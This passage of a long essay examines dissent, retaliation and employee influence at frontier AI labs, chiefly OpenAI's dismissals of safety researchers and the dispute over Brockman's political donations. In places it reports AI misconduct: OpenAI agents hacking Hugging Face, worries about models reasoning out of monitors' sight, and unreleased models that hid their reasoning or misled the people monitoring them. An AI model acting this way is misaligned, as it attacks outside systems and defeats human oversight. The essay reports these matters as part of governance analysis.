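| Staff lack information | Opinions shift when people see other teams' results |
| Few people care | "No opinion" is a common answer even in private |
| Staff sincerely agree | Anonymous answers match signed ones, and people can explain their reasons |

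The most useful study would follow the same people for several years, including after they leave. Two separate surveys could give the same results whether worried employees stopped worrying or resigned. Researchers would also need to compare departure rates among people with different views but similar jobs, since safety researchers might leave faster than salespeople for reasons unrelated to worry. And they would need to ask people what happened when they objected, because a high departure rate among the worried could result from either pressure or better job offers.

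Exit interviews could help answer that last question, but people rarely leave for just one reason, and they may not mention all of their reasons. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines, announced that she was leaving because the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. Both accounts could be true, but an interviewer who heard only one would misjudge why she moved. People who still hold shares or need a reference have another reason to be tactful, so an outsider might get franker answers a year later.

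Open letters provide a crude version of the comparison between anonymous and signed answers. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list of signers for the letter of the same name, 267 of 1,134 signers (24 per cent) were anonymous. About half the signers were anonymous on an earlier letter urging the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands (covered in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). People may be more careful when they ask something of their own bosses than when their bosses agree with them. But the earlier letter also opposed the government, and most of its signers worked at Google, while Anthropic had the most signers on the later one. Neither list includes people who were too afraid or too uninterested to sign.

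After Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote, "It's what we've all been saying", and added that it was "just public-facing now", in a group chat seen by The New York Times (Isaac and Conger, *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*). These employees cared about the issue and had stayed at the company, and they had been talking to each other all along. Their public silence therefore wasn't agreement, though it may have come from discretion as much as fear. Group chats also tend to attract people who already think alike, so "all" may have meant a small group.

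### Surveys of lab staff

No published survey of frontier-lab employees seems to have made these comparisons. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared for their reputations. If the same is true inside the frontier labs, departures and indifference can't explain all the silence there. But "AI workers" is a much wider group than frontier-lab staff. GovAI's older survey, *Broad Expert Consensus for Many AGI Safety and Governance Practices*, included people from AGI labs among its 51 respondents, but it asked what labs should do, not whether staff felt able to object.

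The most relevant project is an anonymous survey that the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) developed with Coventry University. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns people could raise, what stops them and how companies evaluate what they hear. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public. The survey could show how often current employees hold back concerns, unless those who feel silenced are much more likely to respond than everyone else.

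AIWI can't check whether the worried respondents to its survey have left a year later, because respondents don't have to name their employer and AIWI keeps any contact details separate from their answers. An outside researcher could track departures without exposing anyone by giving each participant a code, keeping the list of names away from the lab, and contacting the same people again after they had changed jobs.

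## When a critic is fired, how can retaliation be told from discipline?

OpenAI has fired several people who had criticised how it handled safety or security, and each time the company and the person it fired have given different accounts. Retaliation and ordinary discipline can look the same from outside, because in both cases a critic loses her job and her employer says she broke a rule.

Labs have good reasons for their rules on secrecy. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that in October 2026 the US Justice Department charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The charges are unproven, but a lab that calls its technology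 dangerous would be careless if it never investigated its own staff.

But safety staff often need to talk to outsiders to do their jobs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI then let METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, work in its offices for six days to study how its models had behaved. These visitors needed someone at OpenAI to help them make sense of what they found.

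Suppose the engineer with the strange scores emails them to an outside evaluator who has seen a similar pattern in another lab's model. He may recognise the fault and help her lab avoid a bad release. But the scores may also reveal how the new model works. Her email would then be both good safety work and a breach of confidentiality, so her lab could either thank her or fire her for it.

### What evidence would help

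If a lab fires a critic, a specific written reason is very useful because it commits the lab to a claim she can dispute. She can contest "You sent this file to this person on 4 May" on the facts, but nobody can check "we no longer trust you". A lab that refuses to put its reason in writing may be hiding retaliation, or it may expect a lawsuit and want to say as little as possible.

It also matters whether she could have known the rule. If the lab had told staff never to send test scores outside, she took a known risk. If her colleagues had emailed scores to evaluators for a year and their managers knew, the lab had not been enforcing the rule, and she could fairly ask why it started with her.

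The best evidence would be how the lab treated other people who did the same thing. Suppose ten engineers emailed scores to outsiders and the lab fired only the one who had opposed a launch. It would be hard to believe that the email was the only reason. If the lab also fired a colleague who had emailed scores but never criticised anything, retaliation would look much less likely. But the lab holds the records needed to make this comparison, and outsiders rarely see them.

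Timing is easier to observe, but also easier to misread. A dismissal one week after someone's only objection in five years is suspicious. But if someone raises a concern every two weeks, her dismissal will fall within two weeks of one, whatever the lab's reason for firing her. Safety researchers are often in this position because raising concerns is part of their job.

A lab's explanation should also stay the same. If it first blames her email, then her attendance and then her attitude, it probably didn't give its real reason at the start. Adding details after she has gone public is less suspicious, as long as they fit what the lab said before.

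A firing can also be both retaliation and discipline. A manager who is tired of the engineer's objections might search her email for an offence and find a real one. It then helps to ask whether the lab would have fired a quieter colleague for the same offence. American law on financial whistleblowers uses almost the same test. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that an employee who reported fraud has to show only that the report contributed to her dismissal, not that her employer meant to retaliate. The employer must then show that it would have fired her even without the report. That law would rarely cover a warning about AI, but the test would be useful at any lab.

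### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the security memo

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, in April 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a report that the company also fired his teammate Pavel Izmailov that month and accused both men of leaking information. Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

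He gave a fuller account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being dismissed rather than warned again. He also said a company lawyer had asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the fight over Altman's job in November 2023. Transformer lists him among those who appear not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return.

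If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI treated a criticism as a question of loyalty in a formal investigation. An investigator looking for a leaker has some reason to ask about a suspect's loyalty, but it is harder to see how the loyalty of Aschenbrenner's whole team was relevant to one document. OpenAI replied that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

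OpenAI does seem to have told him which act it objected to. He said that when he asked what was confidential in the document, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was hardly a secret, and said he had removed anything sensitive and that researchers often shared such documents for comment. The two sides therefore disagree more about the rule than about what he did. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* argues that the explicit reason made OpenAI look worse, which may help explain why the company has said less about later dismissals.

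A comparison with other staff could help settle the case, because he wasn't alone in worrying about security. According to an article carried by The Indian Express, five people told reporters that employees had raised such concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board, some of them before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If others took the same complaint to the board and received no warning, that would support OpenAI's version, whereas warnings to them too would support his. The recorder in the conference room suggests that he had identified a real weakness, but he could have been right about security and still broken a rule.

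### Ryan Beiermeister and the adult content

Early in 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the radio station KFGO, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male coworker because of his sex, and she called the accusation "absolutely false".

Aschenbrenner's alleged offence was an exchange with outside researchers, which he could describe as part of his work. Beiermeister's alleged offence, discrimination against a colleague, had nothing to do with her criticism. Her opposition to the erotica plan neither supports nor undermines the company's finding, since she could be right about the plan and still have treated a colleague unfairly. An employer also can't ignore a discrimination complaint because the person it concerns has been arguing with management,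 since any executive could then avoid discipline by objecting to a launch.

An accusation of discrimination would also be an effective way to remove a critic, because an employer has a good reason to keep the details private. The coworker who complained deserves some protection whether or not his complaint was sound. A false finding of discrimination would hurt Beiermeister more than a false accusation of leaking, since many people outside the industry would admire a leaker.

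An outsider judging the case would want to know whether the coworker complained before or after the executive opposed the plan, and whether the person who investigated the complaint reported to anyone who wanted the feature. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated executives who had stayed out of the argument when it reached similar findings about them. Neither side's public statement includes this information. The order of events is weak evidence, because an executive responsible for safety probably objects to many launches.

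### Three dismissals on one afternoon

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak was on its safety team, and Balesni and Wang worked on alignment. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Much of it concerns the notes a reasoning model writes while it works on a problem, known as its chain of thought. Researchers can read these notes to see what the model is planning. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability. By the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose notes people can't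 see. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

He also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, who had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. Korbak also had an official reason to talk to Greenblatt, because he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

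On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

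Their accounts of the reasons come from Hindustan Times and from posts on X quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets, and he had permission to talk to Greenblatt |
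| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |

All three say they never passed confidential information to anyone outside the company and that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies that he was The Information's source.

The three published an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees on 8 October. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they had acted "within the working norms of the time". They wrote that they had talked to board members and top executives about their outside contacts, and they worried that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside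 the company, make sure people could still monitor its models, support open discussion with outside safety researchers, and set out clearly how staff may work with such groups.

In posts the same day, they were blunter about OpenAI's motives. Korbak had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and wrote, "I believe that was why I was fired" (reproduced in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni called the firings "pretextual".

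OpenAI had already answered the letter in an internal memo of 7 October, in which a research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. On 9 October, its research leaders described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" in a public note, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. They also said OpenAI would stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and generally kept employment matters private.

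### Weighing the two accounts

The researchers' best point is that OpenAI gave them no written reason. Its wish to keep employment matters private explains why it wouldn't publish the details, but it could have given them to the three people concerned. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them. thezvi points out that when OpenAI described the further breach of trust, it didn't claim to have told them what the breach was. The company may have had a reason to withhold the details, such as not wanting to reveal how it traces leaks while the source of the story about Astra was still unknown, but the researchers can't rebut an accusation without knowing what it is.

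OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers point to what employees did in practice. Both could be right, because the company was tightening its security at the time. According to The Indian Express, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August. A company that starts to enforce a neglected rule isn't necessarily retaliating against the first people it catches, though it should have warned them.

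The disappearing messages complicate the case for both sides. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. Korbak answered that people throughout Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as basic security. They do protect a conversation from thieves, but they also destroy the record that might have shown an investigator that he had revealed nothing. The setting could therefore make an innocent researcher look guilty and leave him unable to prove otherwise.

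The dismissals came during a campaign that OpenAI might have found inconvenient, but they also followed a leak, which gives the company an innocent explanation for the timing. The leak concerned the kind of design that Balesni and Korbak were campaigning against, so they had a motive to tell the public. That motive would have been a legitimate reason to investigate them early, but it would also have made the leak a convenient excuse for an executive who wanted to fire them for campaigning.

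OpenAI has blamed the handling of sensitive information since its first statement, but its account of the details has been less consistent. Wang says the company fired her for opening an executive's email, yet its spokeswoman later said it had no problem with the access itself. Perhaps OpenAI objected to something Wang did with what she read, but she says she shared it with nobody. Either one of them is wrong or the company has a complaint it hasn't described. OpenAI has also spoken of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, without saying publicly what the pattern was.

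The researchers' posts give OpenAI some support. While he was an employee, Balesni wrote on Twitter that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. thezvi also quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. A company that didn't tolerate criticism would probably have acted sooner. But OpenAI may have tolerated public pessimism about AI more easily than a practical effort to restrict how it designs its models.

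A comparison with the other people the investigators questioned would help most. If some of them had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, it would matter a great deal whether they had been less outspoken. OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups, so some contact with such groups was evidently acceptable.

Balesni himself suggested a third possibility after the Journal's report appeared, writing that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". In that case OpenAI would have fired three people unfairly without meaning to punish anyone for criticism. Tired investigators could easily mistake an employee's frequent contact with outsiders for leaking, especially if the employee was already known for disagreeing with management.

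### What happened next

Members of Congress have asked for some of the missing evidence. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October in which twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and urged Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Such a broad promise would be hard to keep, since safety information can include a model's design.

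The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. By this account, the executives rejected a warning that the attack later made look sound, but they responded to the warning itself and didn't question anyone's loyalty.

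The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements cover what ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes as the first stage of a longer plan. This counts against the idea that OpenAI fired the researchers to shut outsiders out.

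In September Altman had promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that all three saw the new terms as a retreat from that promise. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Balesni recalled that in his last week he had seen auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why any negotiation was needed after Altman's promise. Some limits are normal, though. Anthropic offered METR's people access much like an employee's, but excluded model designs from what its staff should share with them.

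### How a fair dismissal can silence people

Even if OpenAI is right and each of the three did something their colleagues would agree was serious, those colleagues still don't know what it was. An engineer who hears that someone lost his job for forwarding a design document can avoid forwarding design documents. If she knows only that the people OpenAI fired had talked to auditors, used Signal and criticised the company, she has to guess which of these could get her fired. Her safest course is to stop all of them, including the ones OpenAI wants her to continue.

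She may do this even if she mostly believes the company. Say she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that OpenAI has told the truth and a 30 per cent chance that it was punishing critics. If it was punishing critics, she thinks a frank talk with an auditor would carry a one-in-ten risk of losing her job. Her overall risk is then 3 per cent. If the job and her unvested shares are worth $2 million to her, the conversation has an expected cost of $60,000, and nobody will blame her for skipping it. (These figures are invented.)

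Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that staff were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three. Both are repeating what others told them and want OpenAI to look bad, or at least to change. thezvi noticed that current OpenAI staff hadn't commented publicly on the firings, though that needn't mean they were frightened.

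Fear would particularly harm the new assessments. Wang warned that employees might be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". An evaluator can examine training records without anyone's help, but may need an employee to mention that a monitor had been switched off for a week. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This protects the company from rumours, but a nervous employee might wonder whether asking OpenAI to confirm a statement would also reveal who made it.

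OpenAI can't easily solve this by publishing its evidence. thezvi, who is mostly critical of the company, accepts that it might have legal, ethical and practical reasons for silence even if the firings were justified. The details could embarrass the people it fired or reveal the secrets it was trying to protect. OpenAI could still publish clear rules for working with outsiders, as the three requested. The engineer would then know what she can safely do, and OpenAI wouldn't have to disclose what Balesni did in September.

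Clear rules still wouldn't show the engineer whether OpenAI had told the truth about the firings. Its statement that it never fires people for raising concerns wouldn't either, because a company that did fire them would say the same. She would learn more from watching what happens to the next researcher who publicly opposes a launch and strictly follows the confidentiality rules. If that researcher is still there a year later, with the same access and a normal pay rise, the engineer will have a better reason to talk to the auditors.

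## How far have employees changed their leaders' decisions?

On 30 September 2026, the day before OpenAI fired the three researchers, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group. Some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised the group, and staff had argued about it for months. Apart from the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, this is the clearest case of employees at a frontier lab getting at least part of what they wanted from a leader.

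### The fight over Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that may spend unlimited sums on US elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It formed in 2025 to help candidates who favour the AI industry and has campaigned against those who want stricter rules. Brockman and his wife, Anna, promised it $50 million and gave half. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* relays a February 2026 interview in which Brockman tied his political giving to OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures". Some employees were uncomfortable with the size of the gifts. Brockman acknowledged the disagreement and said the company had never had complete consensus.

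No published account suggests that Brockman concluded that anyone who objected had turned against the mission, though a leader who funds a group for the sake of the mission could easily think so.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting that May at which employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of OpenAI's policy and lobbying team, to clarify how the company was connected to the super PAC. The description comes from one unnamed employee.

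Lovely reports that on 1 June the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave staff a preview of a public statement. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, that it did not direct Leading the Future, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, publicly welcomed the statement and added that he disliked a lot of what he had heard about the super PAC. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased that staff could now show it to congressional aides.

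The statement didn't mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC. A month earlier, the head of an affiliated non-profit had told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave any money, and OpenAI says Lehane has no current involvement. The employees got the public clarification they had asked for, but it may have been incomplete.

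Later that month Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the group kept reflecting on the company and had become a distraction for people there, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. He and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He treated his critics' unhappiness as a problem caused by his own decision, which is nearly the opposite of calling them disloyal.

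### Donations to the other side

Some employees also donated to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that tech workers and unions launched in June to counter the industry's political spending (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). By mid-July, seven current OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of this. Three others gave $5,000 each. One of them was Wolfe, so the statement he had welcomed evidently didn't end his opposition.

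Cerón Uribe gave another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores, who narrowly lost his congressional primary in June. The super PAC donations came from one determined and fairly wealthy man, so they are weak evidence of his colleagues' views.

Gifts made directly to candidates are better evidence of wider discontent. Fearn cites an analysis that found people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 to Bores and two other candidates. Cerón Uribe gave only $28,000 of that, and because federal law caps such gifts, no single donor could have given most of the rest. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, add that Anthropic's employees gave in line with their chief executive's politics. This may reflect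 who chooses to work there rather than conformity, since people who want AI regulation have an obvious reason to join Anthropic.

### Did the staff cause the change?

Brockman told staff in June that he had no plans to give more. Neither the press reports of the Guardrails donations nor the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents can explain that message, because both came in July. They may still have discouraged him from changing his mind again, which his wording, "no plans at this time", allowed.

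Outside pressure is harder to separate from staff pressure. Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* quotes Greg Casar, the congressman who later wrote to Altman about the firings, as saying that "the pressure is working". He credited progressives with making the super PAC toxic. In February, customers had also begun a campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions over Brockman's $25 million gift to a group supporting Donald Trump. Bad publicity probably angered some employees and gave the others a better argument. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), summarising Lovely's story, reports that staff warned management about damage to the company's reputation and the loss of talented people to Anthropic. Outsiders could also have warned about the company's reputation, but the warning about departures was credible only because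 it came from employees.

The money Brockman withheld equaled a third of the $75.8 million that Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised by the end of June. But the group kept the first $25 million. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported in late October that the group was spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races.

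In his newsletter, Obsolete, Lovely gives a more cynical account of OpenAI's efforts to distance itself from the super PAC. He argues that people in Washington still think the super PAC really speaks for OpenAI, while some employees now believe it doesn't. If he is right, the company needed only to stop its staff from feeling responsible, and the June statement helped it do so without hurting its political aims.

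OpenAI's changing position on legislation is some evidence that employees can influence their leaders' decisions. Employees had complained about its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks the company stopped supporting that bill and endorsed a much stricter one. It later gave last-minute support to a California bill on independent audits. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that researchers and other employees claimed some credit for OpenAI's new willingness to work with state lawmakers. A spokesperson answered that the company has a lot of internal debate, but that what it sees in its own technology "ultimately drives" its policy.

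People who campaign for a change tend to overrate their part in it, and a company has reason to play that part down, because it doesn't want lawmakers to think that its staff set its policy. Curi's sources also said that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. The employees probably sped up a change that political pressure was already pushing OpenAI towards.

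### A petition the bosses could support

In July 2026, staff from several labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to pace the development of AI. In a post quoted by thezvi, Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later fired, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier-lab employees.

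This is a large number of people to take a public position on their own industry, but most signers had little reason to expect trouble at work, because OpenAI endorsed the letter and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. They were also asking the government to act, so their own employers could agree without cancelling anything.

The letter could still make later dissent easier. An engineer who sees that several colleagues on her floor have signed it knows she isn't alone, and Asch's participants conformed much less when they had a single ally. An executive who had endorsed the letter would also find it awkward to tell her that wanting a slower pace proves she doesn't belong.

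### The Pentagon and Google

Opposing military deals was riskier for staff because their employers wanted the contracts. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

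Google staff protested again in February 2026, when many signed the partly anonymous letter urging Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands and back Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI employees signed it too, but Altman still announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February.

At Anthropic, the researchers and the company's leaders had started on the same side. After the company's clash with the administration, its leaders tried to reach an agreement with the Pentagon. Curi writes that researchers complicated the effort but doesn't explain how. One plausible explanation is that Anthropic's negotiators knew that giving up too much could lose them people who had joined because of the company's limits. In that case, the researchers would have restrained their leaders without defying an order, by holding the company to a position it had already taken.

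### Why a lab listens to its researchers

Labs can't easily replace their best researchers. Curi reports that competition for them in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies let them criticise rivals and discuss the AI race fairly freely on X. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. This fits Hirschman's argument that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave.

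Suppose a decision makes each of 20 leading researchers 10 percentage points more likely to resign, and losing one would cost the lab $10 million in delays and recruitment. The expected cost is $20 million. If the decision has the same effect on 200 office staff who would each cost $50,000 to replace, the expected cost is $1 million. (These figures are invented.) A lab that cared only about money would give the researchers' objections far more weight, even if both groups made the same argument.

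A threat to leave is most useful when a competitor handles the disputed issue differently. An OpenAI researcher who disliked Brockman's politics could go to Anthropic, whose leaders supported regulation. A researcher who wants her lab to stop training stronger models has no frontier lab to move to, because they all train them. Coxon left the industry altogether. Staff may therefore have more power over a lab's politics than over whether it keeps training stronger models.

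Leaders can also use employees' threat to quit for their own purposes. Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* contains texts from November 2023 in which Altman, who was trying to regain his job, suggested a "petition of everyone saying they will quit". The staff who signed the letter that followed were also helping one leader defeat others.

### Employees without that protection

The OpenAI employees named in the dispute over Leading the Future are nearly all researchers or research engineers. Recruiters or junior testers may have had the same opinion, but a competitor probably wouldn't be as quick to hire them if they lost their jobs. Reporters also look for well-known researchers, and some other staff may not have cared about a super PAC, so their absence from these stories doesn't prove that they were afraid.

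An employee whose right to live in the United States depends on her job has more to lose by dissenting. If she has an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, she usually has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. A famous researcher on the same visa could probably find a sponsor within a week, so the visa matters most for people the lab can easily replace. Federal law also bars foreigners without permanent residence from donating to American campaigns. These employees couldn't have given to Guardrails Alliance, so the donation records are not evidence of their views.

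Contractors who label data or test a model's answers are often in the weakest position. The lab may not employ them, and it can end the arrangement without calling it a dismissal. A contractor might be the first to notice that a model gives dangerous advice, but she may have no access to the Slack channel where Brockman's critics wrote to him.

How people protest also matters. In 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins over its cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, saying that they had disrupted its offices. An employer has better grounds to object to an occupied office than to a letter. But people without bargaining power may turn to disruption because their letters get no reply.

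### Warnings about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* recounts employees' warnings that the companies were struggling to control models more powerful than any they had released. Some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

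Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some sources thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Staff also argued about whether to keep future models for internal use only. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* adds that several employees thought executives had become "out of touch with the severity of safety risks" and might put profit first. Such criticism and the calls for a halt go well beyond agreeing that AI is dangerous.

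OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen its security. Both companies addressed the danger without questioning the employees' loyalty. But it isn't clear whether either company acted because staff objected, and neither promised to stop training.

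Most of the sources were unnamed, so readers can't tell how senior they were, how many still worked at the labs, or whether they had first raised the matter with a manager. Two dozen people could represent a widespread view or a few worried teams. Their anonymity also doesn't prove that they feared punishment for disagreeing, because anyone who described an unreleased model to a reporter would probably be breaking a confidentiality rule, even at a lab that welcomed their opinion. Casar said that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, but they would need permission or legal protection to speak in any detail.

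### Tolerance or bargaining power

Sneha Revanur, who founded the policy group Encode, told Fearn that she took the Guardrails donations as a sign that staff can criticise OpenAI's leaders and even "flatly oppose" what they do. The fired researchers said something similar about the company before that week. They wrote in their open letter, which Engadget quotes, that they could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that this was part of what made OpenAI special. They had little reason to flatter the company, since they were accusing it of treating them unfairly.

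But the donations are weaker evidence of tolerance than Revanur suggests. OpenAI was defending Brockman's gift as a personal matter, so it could hardly object when its employees made personal gifts to the other side. California law also forbids employers to control their workers' political activity by threatening to fire them. An employee who donates to a campaign therefore has legal protection that she may not have if she asks to delay a launch.

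Another possibility is that OpenAI tolerates criticism only from people it needs to keep. That would explain why researchers appear so often in the success stories, but it doesn't fit the October dismissals very well. Two of the three people dismissed were well known for their work on monitoring AI models. Their bargaining power evidently didn't protect them, whether the company was punishing dissent or enforcing its secrecy rules.

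How disruptive a request is may matter as much as who is asking. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that the two employees who had warned executives about model tests before the Hugging Face attack saw no new security measures in response. Their request could have delayed a release, whereas Brockman could keep his $25 million without delaying anything.

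## What makes open disagreement safer?

The engineer's two-week delay would set her lab back more than what Brockman's critics were asking for, and the lab may not be afraid to lose her. But whether people listen to her also depends on how the lab runs its meetings, which it can change fairly easily. Psychologists have tested several ways of running a discussion, mostly on students and never at an AI lab. They usually measured what groups talked about, not what happened to dissenters afterwards, so their results are a better guide to getting an objection heard than to protecting the person who makes it.

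### Leaders who speak last

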